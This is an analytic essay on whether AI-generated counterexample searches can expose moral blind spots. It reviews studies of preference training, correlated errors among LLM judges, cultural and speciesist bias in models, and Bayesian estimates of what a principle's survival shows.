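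After training on raters' preferences, a judge model can almost always give a verdict that only a narrow majority of raters prefer. Suppose a pretrained model gives each of two moral verdicts half the time, and 55% of raters prefer the first. A standard reward model would set the difference in reward at the logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. If β is 10, the odds become 7.4 to 1, and the trained model gives the first verdict 88% of the time. If β is 20, it does so 98% of the time.

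Dierking and colleagues studied the effect by training separate copies of three models towards each side of six cultural disagreements on everyday questions, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. With the simplest training method, the copies soon chose the trained side on almost every new question. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training.

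They also told the models outright to answer from the other side. The models did this well at first but got worse as training went on. When a model failed, it was usually because it could no longer identify which of the two answers expressed the requested view, not because it refused. The ability lasted longer when models answered in their own words, but it declined there too. Further training only on recognising the two views restored much of it.

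If this happens in the models that people use, a search could lose objections at both stages. The judge would lean towards the trained view, and a generator prompted to argue for an unfashionable view might do it badly. Unlike most work on the subject, the experiment varied the training and measured how the answers changed, so it shows that the training caused the change. But the researchers deliberately used a one-sided signal, whereas developers combine many aims, and the researchers don't claim to describe deployed models. They also chose which side to favour, so the models learned an experimenter's preference rather than the outlook of a period.

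Developers also train models to be harmless, and what counts as harmless depends partly on what people now find offensive. This training might discourage models from questioning taboos. In a small, informal trial, an experimenter asked three Claude models and two OpenAI models, ten times each, for present-day taboos that might deserve questioning. The prompt included the example of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689. The experimenter limited the request to taboos on what people say, not what they do, and excluded any view that a large group openly defends.

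The models named real taboos much of the time. GPT-4o did worst, and models that reason at length before answering made fewer mistakes. Some mistakes were odd. With an earlier version of the prompt, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a taboo against saying that you can have a deeper relationship with a person than with a dog.

The trial suggests that harmlessness training doesn't stop a generator from raising forbidden subjects when someone asks for them. It doesn't show how much the training otherwise inhibits them, because it included no comparison with models that lacked the training. The experimenter was the only person who scored the answers, and did so partly by judging whether they would be uncomfortable to post in public. The models may also have remembered some answers from published lists of taboos, and at least one reader who saw a selection found them all familiar.

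A taboo also differs from a blind spot. People who enforce a taboo usually have some idea of what they are forbidding, but an error that nobody has noticed can persist without one. A model could therefore be excellent at listing the subjects that people of its time refuse to discuss and still miss those that have never occurred to them.

### How a judge can side with the majority

Jiang and colleagues also tested models as judges. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average with the models' scores. The scores matched less closely for answers on which people disagreed. This is partly expected, because an average of conflicting ratings is a less reliable target. The ratings also measured general quality, not morality. Still, a judge that is less dependable on disputed cases could misjudge an objection ahead of its time, which may at first persuade only a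 few people.

Someone running a search might try to correct for this by asking a model to judge on behalf of absent people, much as the Valladolid panel might have asked what the peoples of the Americas would say. The model's judgments should be treated with caution. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of the moral values of people in 48 countries with a survey of 90,802 people. The models did better on Western societies and misjudged others, especially in the Middle East.

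*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how an average person in each country would answer a moral questionnaire, and later ran similar tests on models from Meta and Google. The models overestimated how much people in countries such as the United States and Canada care about moral matters overall, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Asking in local languages did not remove these errors. The survey also has weaknesses, since people answered it online and may be better educated or more connected than their neighbours.

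The models also tended to underestimate how much people care about purity, meaning the avoidance of what is degrading or unholy. Suppose a principle forbids only harm to the living, and a generator proposes the counterexample of a man who secretly defiles a stranger's corpse. A model judging on behalf of people in Morocco might underestimate how much they would mind, and so dismiss the case too easily.

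This error is easier to establish than most because researchers can check the models' guesses against surveys of what people value. But it is a factual error about other people's morals, and the models' own moral verdicts could be better or worse than those guesses. Inheritance from the training text is a plausible explanation. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the pattern probably reflects both the training data and the later work of making models suitable as chatbots. He also said estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, which would make sense if those countries supply more of the text. But the researchers didn't vary the training, so they couldn't separate these causes.

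### Harm to animals as a contested test

The ideal test of a judge would use a moral error that people today fail to recognise, but there is no agreed list of such errors. Researchers have instead studied how models treat harm to animals, particularly on farms. People openly disagree about whether this harm is a serious wrong, so it is at most a possible blind spot. A reader who thinks ordinary farming is acceptable can take the same results as a sign of good judgment.

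Suppose a generator tests the repaired principle about harm and convenience with the case of a farmer who keeps a pig in a stall too small to turn round in, because this makes pork cheaper. The harm is serious, the pig hasn't consented, and the benefit to people is modest. A judge could reply that a pig is not "someone", or that it has no rights for the farmer to violate. A judge in a slave-owning society could have said the same about a slave. The resemblance doesn't prove the reply wrong about pigs, but it shows how easily a judge could dismiss the case without disputing any of the facts.

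Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found something like this on a large scale in *Speciesism in AI*. With a model's help, they wrote 1,003 statements to express speciesism, the worse treatment of animals because of their species. In one, the speaker loves a new pigskin jacket, and in another, a pheasant hunter enjoys the thrill of the shot. The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. The answers hardly varied when the researchers repeated the questions, so asking the same model ten times would probably not have helped.

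The two answers are consistent if one thinks that treating species differently is often justified. It is less clear what justifies treating one use of animals differently from another. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. The researchers note that this broadly follows Western custom. People need food more than fur coats, which could justify part of the ranking, but that would not explain why the models condemned leather about as often as meat. In a separate writing task, models often made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

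Other results fit less well with the idea that the models just repeat majority opinion. On a standard questionnaire, they expressed slightly less speciesism than people do, although they may have seen the questionnaire in training. When they had to choose, however, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. They also disagreed with each other, with Llama 3.3 70B condemning 53% of the statements and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 19%. If the developers used similar public text, as seems likely, much of that difference came from choices the developers made later. So the evidence shows that the judge's verdicts clearly resemble present custom, and inheritance from the training text is probably one of several causes.

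*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten recent models would consider animal welfare unprompted. The models acted as travel agents for customers who never mentioned it. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, with options including a bullfight, a flamenco show and a cathedral tour. The test covers tourism, so it provides little direct evidence about farms. But the model's position is closer to a generator's than a judge's, because nobody has raised the objection for it.

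An agent choosing at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst two 19%. These scores partly reflect the design. The researchers made the harmful option the closest match to what the customer asked for, so a model that ignored animals and tried only to please the customer would also have scored well below 65%.

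The models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a camel ride in Morocco only 2% of the time. The researchers measured how much news coverage, web searching and Wikipedia text about each activity dealt with animal welfare. The more of this attention an activity had attracted, the more often the models tended to avoid it, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). We would expect this if models notice objections that people have already written about. But there were only thirteen activities, the researchers could not see the training text, and the activities that attract the most criticism may simply be the cruellest.

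When the researchers described the travel agency as an ethical company that favours experiences good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, the same models' share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. So the models could often act on the objection once the prompt mentioned animals, but with a real blind spot, the person writing the prompt would not know what to mention.

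## Working out what a principle's survival shows

When a principle survives a search for counterexamples, its survival supports it only to the extent that the search would probably have found a flaw if there had been one. Someone who glances under a bed and sees nothing has learned something about whether a suitcase is there, but very little about whether a contact lens is, because a lens is easy to miss.

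Let d be the probability that a search finds a flaw of a given kind. A principle with such a flaw survives with probability 1 − d. Assume for now that the search never rejects a sound principle. Survival is then 1/(1 − d) times as likely if the principle is sound as if it has the flaw. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the prior odds that the principle is sound rather than flawed by this number, called the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are even and d is 0.95, they rise to 20 to 1. If d is 0.5, they rise to 2 to 1. If d is 0, the odds stay even, however long the search runs.

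d depends on both the generator and the judge, because the generator may fail to propose the case that exposes a flaw, and the judge may reject it. If the generator proposes such a case nine times in ten but the judge accepts it only one time in ten, d is 0.09. A perfect generator would raise d only to 0.1.

Real judges sometimes accept bad objections, and so condemn sound principles. This doesn't change what survival shows if bad objections condemn sound and flawed principles at the same rate. If that rate is 30%, a sound principle survives with probability 0.7 and a flawed one with probability 0.7 × (1 − d), so the ratio is still 1/(1 − d). Bad objections matter much more if they lead the judge to condemn sound principles more often than flawed ones. A judge in a slave-owning society might think that an ordinary, well-run household refutes the principle that nobody may own a person. If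 the search condemned half of all sound principles for reasons like this, and none of those with the age's own error, principles with that error would be twice as likely to survive as sound ones, and survival would be evidence against soundness.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before the search, we give the principle a probability of 0.5 of being sound, 0.3 of having a visible flaw, meaning an error that critics of the time can recognise, and 0.2 of having a blind-spot flaw, meaning an error that those critics share and so tend to miss. The principle then survives a search that catches 95% of visible flaws and no blind-spot flaws, and never rejects a sound principle.

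| | Before | Chance of surviving | Before × chance | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.50 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Visible flaw | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Blind-spot flaw | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 0.715, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The search has raised the probability of "sound" from 0.50 to 0.70 and left little chance of a visible flaw. If a second search also catches 95% of the remaining visible flaws, "sound" rises to 0.713. Further searches cannot raise it above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714, so the first search provides nearly all the evidence that this kind of search can provide.

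The probability of a blind-spot flaw has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.28, even though the principle passed the test. Similarly, an X-ray of a sore wrist shows fractures but not torn ligaments, so a clear X-ray makes both a healthy wrist and a torn ligament more likely. The search removes one explanation and leaves the other two in the same 5 to 2 ratio as before.

These figures apply to one fixed principle. If an objection succeeds and someone repairs the principle, the new version needs its own starting probabilities, and only tests of that version count towards its survival. If someone wrote it after attempt 9,900 of 10,000, it has been tested only in the last 100 attempts, so the full total is little evidence in its favour.

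### Ten critics who may share a mistake

A search may catch some blind-spot flaws. Suppose visible flaws have been ruled out, so the probability that the principle is sound is 0.714, and ten more critics examine it. Each has a 0.1 probability of catching a blind-spot flaw.

If the critics' failures are independent, the probability that all ten miss the flaw is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Ten rather poor critics are therefore equivalent to one fairly good critic with a d of 0.65, and surviving them raises the probability that the principle is sound to 0.88.

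At the other extreme, all ten critics catch the same one in ten blind-spot flaws and miss the rest. The probability that all ten miss such a flaw is then 0.9, the same as for one critic, and a principle's survival raises the probability that it is sound only to 0.74. Each critic catches the same share of flaws in both versions, so testing the critics one at a time would not show which version is true.

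### How often models err alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

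Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The percentages also cover only questions that both models got wrong. For a counterexample search, we need to know how often two models get the same question wrong.

A simulation of hiring in the same study comes closer. The researchers had 20 models rate applicants, and each imaginary firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, as ranked by its model. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the models were not necessarily making the same mistake. But when one model undervalued an applicant, another model would not reliably correct the error.

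Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise the right answer to a question it got wrong. A moral judge that shares a principle's flaw would presumably fail to recognise a good objection to it.

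Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The nine were all wrong about as often as two or three independent judges with the same average error rate would be. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

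Kohli calculates the effective number of judges as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise the effective number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli's figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of items, so people share mistakes too, though apparently fewer.

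*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that a panel of 32 models was still worth only about two effective votes on the same kind of task. That figure counts only whether each answer was right or wrong. When the researchers also considered how the models' answers differed from the spread of human answers, the figure was between 2.3 and 6.5, depending on the measure and the set of items. The effective number of judges therefore depends on what the judges are used for.

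Using more capable models doesn't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers to a request was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. For ten judges built from five smaller, openly available models, the average correlation was only 0.21, so by the formula they are worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adjusting for question difficulty made little difference to the leading models' correlation.

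Leading and smaller models shared few mistakes with each other. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%. A counterexample search needs only one good case, even if most of its critics miss the flaw. A weaker critic that makes different mistakes may therefore help a search more than it helps a vote.

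Hossain and colleagues warn that an effective number of 3.5 doesn't mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten. For the same reason, putting 3.5 critics into the calculation above wouldn't give a reliable result. The calculation needs the probability that all the critics miss the flaw, as in Kohli's 51 items. As a rough guide, if ten moral critics overlapped as much as Kohli's nine judges and were worth two or three independent ones, a principle's survival would raise the probability that it is sound to 0.76 or 0.77. This suggests that ten leading models are closer to the pessimistic case than to the optimistic one.

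### Agreement on moral questions

None of these tests concerned moral blind spots, for which nobody has a set of known correct answers. So on moral questions researchers can measure only whether models agree, and the models would agree whether they were all right or all shared a mistake.

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and models 500 short moral problems. Three leading models agreed with each other's verdicts 91% of the time, and the human annotators agreed with each other's 88% of the time. The gap between models and people was larger for their reasons. For everyday wrongs, both chose from ten principles, such as harm, gratitude and keeping promises. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, the overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people. A panel of models may therefore consider fewer reasons when testing a principle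 than a panel of people whose verdicts agree almost as often.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. Most of the other 21 were cases that moral philosophers already dispute, such as torturing a terrorist to find a ticking bomb. We would expect this pattern if models' verdicts differ mainly where their training texts conflict, but also if the 79 scenarios were easier.

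Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose what to do in situations taken from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. The models' overall preferences among ten values were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The comparison exaggerates the contrast because each person answered about 110 questions and most of the models answered 15,000, so chance affected the people's measured preferences far more. Models with the same overall preferences can also disagree about many particular cases.

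### Where the 0.2 could come from

Once visible flaws are ruled out, the starting probability of a blind-spot flaw determines how much survival can raise the probability that a principle is sound. If "sound" still starts at 0.5 and the search catches no blind-spot flaws, survival can raise it to at most 0.91 when the starting probability of a blind-spot flaw is 0.05 instead of 0.2. When that starting probability is 0.4, the limit is 0.56.

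Williams gives two arguments for thinking that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. The inductive argument is that almost every society we know of has had serious moral blind spots, and we are in much the same position, so we probably have some too. Williams points out that the Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. He says it would be "un-Copernican" to assume that ours is the one generation to have got everything right. The first generation to do so will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

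The disjunctive argument does not rely on history. A society can go badly wrong about who has moral standing, what harms people, how to punish, what it owes to the poor or to future generations, and much else. Suppose we are 95% confident of having avoided catastrophe on each of 15 independent questions. The probability that we have avoided it on all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%. It would then be slightly more likely than not that we are catastrophically wrong about at least one question, even though we are confident about each one.

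The 46% figure is correct only if the questions are independent. Williams notes that some possible errors exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. That makes it more likely that we are making at least one error. If all 15 possible errors excluded each other, the probability of having avoided them all would fall to 25%. But several errors could also stem from a single mistake about who matters. They would then tend to occur together, and the probability of having avoided them all would be higher than 46%.

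Both arguments concern a whole society, whereas the 0.2 concerns one principle. A society with a hundred accepted principles, one of them terribly wrong, fits Williams's conclusion, but a principle picked at random would have only a 1% chance of being the wrong one. One way to estimate the risk for a single principle is to count the places where it could go wrong. The repaired principle about harm and convenience depends on who counts as "someone", what counts as serious harm, what counts as consent, and who has a right to what. If each of these four has an independent 5% chance of serious error, the chance of at least one such error is about 19%.

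That is close to 0.2, but much of it may belong under visible flaws, since people already argue about most of the errors on Williams's list. We can't count issues that nobody has raised, so the historical argument is better support for blind-spot flaws in particular.

The evidence from past moral errors is a biased sample. Historians of moral error write about slavery and the Inquisition, not about the many dull principles that people in those societies also accepted and that still seem right, such as that one should return what one borrows. This makes a randomly chosen principle seem more likely to be wrong than it is. The sample also omits any error that we still share with the Romans, which has the opposite effect. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

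Some people doubt that the list shows errors at all. In an online discussion of Williams's paper, one commenter objected that people in a hundred years may condemn us, but theirs would be just another point of view. Karnofsky, in *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time*, reports a similar response to his own writing, that future people will simply have different opinions. The objection is a good one against anyone who defines moral error as whatever posterity will reject, but Williams instead assumes that slavery really was wrong. A reader who agrees has enough evidence of moral error without knowing what later generations will think. A reader who thinks that no age's morality is better than another's has no reason to use the labels "sound" and "flawed" in the table either.

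The induction also assumes that the present is like the past. *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), an essay on Williams's paper, identifies this as the weaker premise but defends it, arguing that it would be arrogant to think we now have complete moral knowledge. A critic could accept that we have plenty left to learn and still argue that we find our mistakes faster than the Romans did, because more people can read, publish and complain, including many whom earlier societies silenced. If so, we should lower the 0.2 and raise d.

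Williams has a partial reply. He fears that we lack a marketplace of ideas in which good ones win, since many laypeople and legislators still reject evolution and experts in ethics disagree. But evolution is a truth that failed to spread after people had found it. A counterexample search needs only one critic to find the objection, although that critic must still convince the judge.

Feeling certain is also a poor reason for lowering the 0.2. Sevilla reports in *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* that Beckstead finds "widespread, correlated, biased moral error" in the past, even on matters where people were very confident. Beckstead concludes that our own moral judgments are subject to errors that are hard to detect and correct. So 0.2 is a defensible guess for a principle about who counts and who has rights, but it is probably too high for one about returning borrowed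 books.

### When survival shows more than agreement with the age

If d is 0 for blind-spot flaws, a sound principle and one with a blind-spot flaw both survive, so survival is no evidence for one over the other. A sceptic could rightly say that survival then shows only that no flaw visible to the age was found. This still makes the principle more likely to be sound than an untested one, which is why survival raised the probability of "sound" from 0.50 to 0.70 in the example.

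The probability that the whole search, including all its critics and judges, catches a blind-spot flaw is d. The sceptic's claim is false if d is above 0, but it is close to true if d is small. The table again starts with visible flaws eliminated and "sound" at 0.714.

| d for blind-spot flaws | Likelihood ratio | "Sound" after survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.77 |
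| 0.5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.96 |

To become 95% confident that the principle is sound, we would need it to survive a search that catches about 87% of blind-spot flaws. Surviving a search that catches only 10% is some evidence that the principle is sound, contrary to the sceptic's claim, but too little to make much difference in practice.

Saying that a surviving principle agrees with "the age" is also too broad. In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' average preferences closely matched those of the human participants, but all the participants were born and living in the United States. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models portrayed the world's moral views as uniform and rather liberal, and presented most topics as more acceptable than surveys show. A principle might therefore survive even though many people alive today could say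 what is wrong with it. That would be easier to fix than a real blind spot, because researchers could ask them.

The value of d also varies among blind-spot flaws. Suppose a search catches 80% of those that conflict with something else people of the time believe, as slavery conflicted with the Quakers' golden rule, and none of those that don't. If the two kinds are equally common, the average d is 0.4, and survival raises the probability that the principle is sound to 0.81. Most of the remaining blind-spot flaws are then ones the search can't catch, so repeating it helps less than an average of 0.4 would suggest and could never raise the probability above 0.83.

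## Whether text from one age confines the search to that age

If a search can never catch blind-spot flaws, its d for them is 0, and a principle's survival is no evidence of whether it has one. There are three serious arguments that d is above 0 for a language model trained on the text of one age. They make it more believable that a generator could propose the right case, but they do much less to show that a judge would accept it.

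### Old books and living dissenters

Training text collected today comes from many ages. A large training set presumably includes Gregory of Nyssa and the Germantown Quakers as well as Aristotle and Sepúlveda, and many living people who reject what their neighbours believe. Even if nearly all of today's critics miss an error, somebody may have written the objection down, and a model may have learned from it.

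In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) give a philosophical version of this argument. They regard language models as small copies of society that retain its history and disagreements. They imagine a model whose answer is that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. Developers would normally train this answer away, but Pock and colleagues suggest that it may reveal a moral outlook that exists in society. They conclude that models without such corrections might help people improve their moral philosophy. Their case rests on a general theory of meaning, so it gives a reason to look for buried dissent in models but doesn't show how much is there.

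The text also contains many dissenters who were wrong. In the seventeenth century, some people protested against slavery, and others protested with equal conviction against stage plays, long hair on men and lending at interest. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 objections to present moral opinion, of which 10 are right. Even a good judge, one that accepts nine in ten of the right objections and only one in ten of the wrong ones, would accept 9 right objections and 99 wrong ones. Only one in twelve of the accepted objections would be right, and the search would condemn many sound principles.

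Whether a stricter judge would help depends on the standard it applies. If it requires objections to seem plausible to people today, it will reject any that are ahead of their time along with the wild ones. Gregory is easy to pick out now because nearly everyone has come to agree with him, but his own congregation didn't have that consensus to guide them.

The model generating counterexamples may well learn from old dissent in its training text, so there is less reason to worry that it will fail to propose some of them. This doesn't help with an error that every age has shared, because the text then contains no dissent to learn from.

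### Conclusions that nobody wrote down

A model might also reach a new objection by reasoning from what people already accept, as the Germantown Quakers did from the golden rule. Models are well suited to this because the work is mostly tedious. A list of 1,000 accepted moral judgments contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. No philosopher will check them all for conflicts, so some conflicts may have gone unnoticed because nobody compared the judgments involved.

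Facts can also reveal conflicts between widely held moral views. Many people accept that nobody's prospects in life should depend on an accident of birth, such as sex or skin colour. Most also accept that a rich country may turn away people born elsewhere who want to work there. These views conflict because where someone is born is an accident of birth too, and it makes an enormous difference to what they can earn. Philosophers found this conflict long ago, but a thorough AI search might find others that they have missed.

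Logic shows only that the two judgments and the fact can't all be true. Someone could resolve the contradiction by concluding that rich countries should open their borders, or that it is acceptable after all for some accidents of birth to affect people's prospects. Most people today would probably prefer the second conclusion. Both are consistent, so choosing between them requires some other reason, and a model that relies on present opinion will usually favor keeping the present practice.

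In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, sees the same difficulty, although he is fairly hopeful about AI. He wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He grants that careful reflection may only make someone's beliefs more consistent, and that a person with the wrong starting points may stay wrong.

The choice between giving up a principle and giving up a practice isn't always arbitrary, though. If twenty other judgments depend on the principle and none depend on the practice, consistency favours giving up the practice. The Quakers, for example, could hardly abandon the golden rule to save slave-owning. But this works only against an error that stands more or less alone. Aristotle's defence of slavery fitted his views on the soul and the body, on men and women, and on humans and animals, so keeping it would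 have required fewer changes to his other beliefs than rejecting it. We should therefore expect consistency checking to catch isolated errors fairly well, and to protect errors that many of a society's other beliefs depend on.

### Drawing moral judgments out of a base model

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how well a model can judge moral claims using consistency alone. They used base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, and gave them no human labels. An algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization sorted a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," into true and false.

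The algorithm begins by labelling a few claims at random. It then proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and calculates a score for the whole set:

score = Σ log p(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − a penalty for contradictions

The probability p comes from the base model. The score is high when each label is the one the model would predict from the rest and no two labels contradict each other. The algorithm keeps any proposed label that raises the score, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck on a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.

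The method worked well by the usual measure, agreement with crowdsourced judgments. Alizadeh and colleagues drew 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million such judgments. For all four base models, at least 81% of the labels matched the crowd's. The post-trained chatbot versions did worse, even with many worked examples in the prompt. On ETHICS, another collection, the method raised one small model, Mistral 7B, from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgments, but only from 49% to 60% on judging which of two experiences is more pleasant.

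This is good evidence that base models already have a lot of moral judgment before post-training. It can't show that they depart from present opinion, because the researchers scored them against it. The Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of what is right. The ETHICS researchers recruited English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, required strong agreement among them (four out of five, for example), and discarded ambiguous items. That is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it also removes claims on which a minority might have been right.

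Suppose the crowd is wrong about 5 claims in 100. If models are scored on agreement with the crowd, one that gets every claim right scores 95%, while one that copies the crowd scores 100%. Mistral disagreed with the crowd on about 4% of the everyday judgments. Some of those disagreements could in principle be insights, but they all count as mistakes. If Athenian citizens had supplied both the text and the labels, a model could have scored high while approving of slavery.

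Another test might seem to avoid this problem. The researchers adapted it from Delphi, an earlier experiment on machine moral judgment that combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. They counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a right for a group. Base models erred in 12% of cases, chatbots in 10%, and the coherence method in 4%. Consistency may therefore have removed some prejudice by making the model treat groups such as poor people as it treats everyone else.

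But the statements say that people *have* these rights, and one of the groups is North Koreans. A model that denies that North Koreans have the right to leave their country may be describing North Korea accurately. All the models made fewer errors when the statements used "should have" instead, which suggests that some of the original errors were descriptions like this. The Declaration is also about as official a statement of modern moral opinion as there is, so a model that applies it more evenly has corrected a failure to meet the age's own standard.

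There are theoretical reasons to expect the method to stay close to its training text. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses a family of methods that includes both this one and debate between models. It defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers and argues that the pretrained model already contains the useful signal. Maximising coherence then means choosing the set of answers that the pretrained model can describe most briefly. This set can differ from the answers the model gives one at a time, as Mistral's improvement shows, but the pretrained model, and so its training text, still determines which sets are probable.

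The method could also find what most people would call wrong instead of what is wrong. The two ideas give the same label to almost every claim in these collections, and both give a tidy, predictable set of labels. They differ only where most people are mistaken, which is where we need to know which one the model has found. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that every method it studied did worse when the data contained some prominent feature other than truth. The methods were also often overconfident on normative questions. The paper warns that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct answers to compare against.

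Alizadeh and colleagues themselves note that the method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the base model. An objection that hardly anyone has thought of is unlikely to be prominent there.

### New mathematics, and why morality is harder

Language models can do more than repeat their training text. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), language models proposed changes to computer programs, and an automatic test scored each result. The system found a method nobody had written down before, which multiplies two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires.

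If models can find new mathematics, they can presumably also write a new moral objection. But the mathematical discovery required a reliable test as well as a model that could produce new ideas, because most proposals in such a search are useless and the test has to filter them out. Anyone who doubts the method for multiplying grids of numbers can check the algebra, and the result doesn't depend on whether mathematicians like it.

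Moral verdicts have no agreed equivalent. A computer can check that a verdict follows from a principle and some facts, just as it can check that a theorem follows from axioms. But this only tests consistency, and when a principle and a verdict conflict, we still have to decide which to give up. Joe Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that ethics never provides the feedback that forecasting does, where one can wait and see. We can learn how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but they could agree on a wrong answer.

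Bentham's Bulldog would reply that people know many things they can't check, for example, that stars don't cease to exist when they recede beyond the visible universe and that the world didn't begin five minutes ago complete with false memories. He argues that engineers can plausibly copy whatever enables humans to know such things. This seems right to the extent that a lack of proof doesn't make moral knowledge impossible. But nearly everyone already agrees about these examples, whereas someone judging a search needs to recognise a correct objection that nearly everyone rejects. The examples give no reason to think that people or models can do that reliably.

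### How good AI might become at philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60%" odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He doesn't say when, so the estimate doesn't cover searches run with today's models. He thinks current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. Even if AIs never find the right answers, he expects them to come closer than humans.

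His reasons are general. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress could be quick once there are many capable AIs. Humans evolved some ability at philosophy without being selected for it, and developers could aim for it directly. He also describes several ways to build such AIs, including Carl Shulman's proposal for choosing among methods of reasoning.

In another of these plans, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. The graders are supposed to reward skill, whether or not they agree with the answer. But Bentham's Bulldog allows that a sufficiently wrong answer is evidence of bad reasoning, and graders can only use their own views to decide what is sufficiently wrong. A grader in 1550 might have thought the claim that heretics should be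 left in peace was wrong enough to show bad reasoning. He showed some awareness of this danger in an interview on Forethought's podcast, where he discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

He would also treat agreement between different models as a sign of truth. It would be a good sign if the models erred independently, but the available measurements suggest that leading models often err together. He is also reassured that AIs trained on human data will pick up many human intuitions, such as that pointless pain is bad. But the same training could pass on whatever intuitions led people astray, which would make blind spots harder to find.

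Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, instead wants AIs that do philosophy in ways humans would endorse on reflection. He thinks of philosophy as a way of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AIs will often have to do. He separates whether an AI can do such philosophy (capability) from whether it will (disposition). He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, so disposition worries him more.

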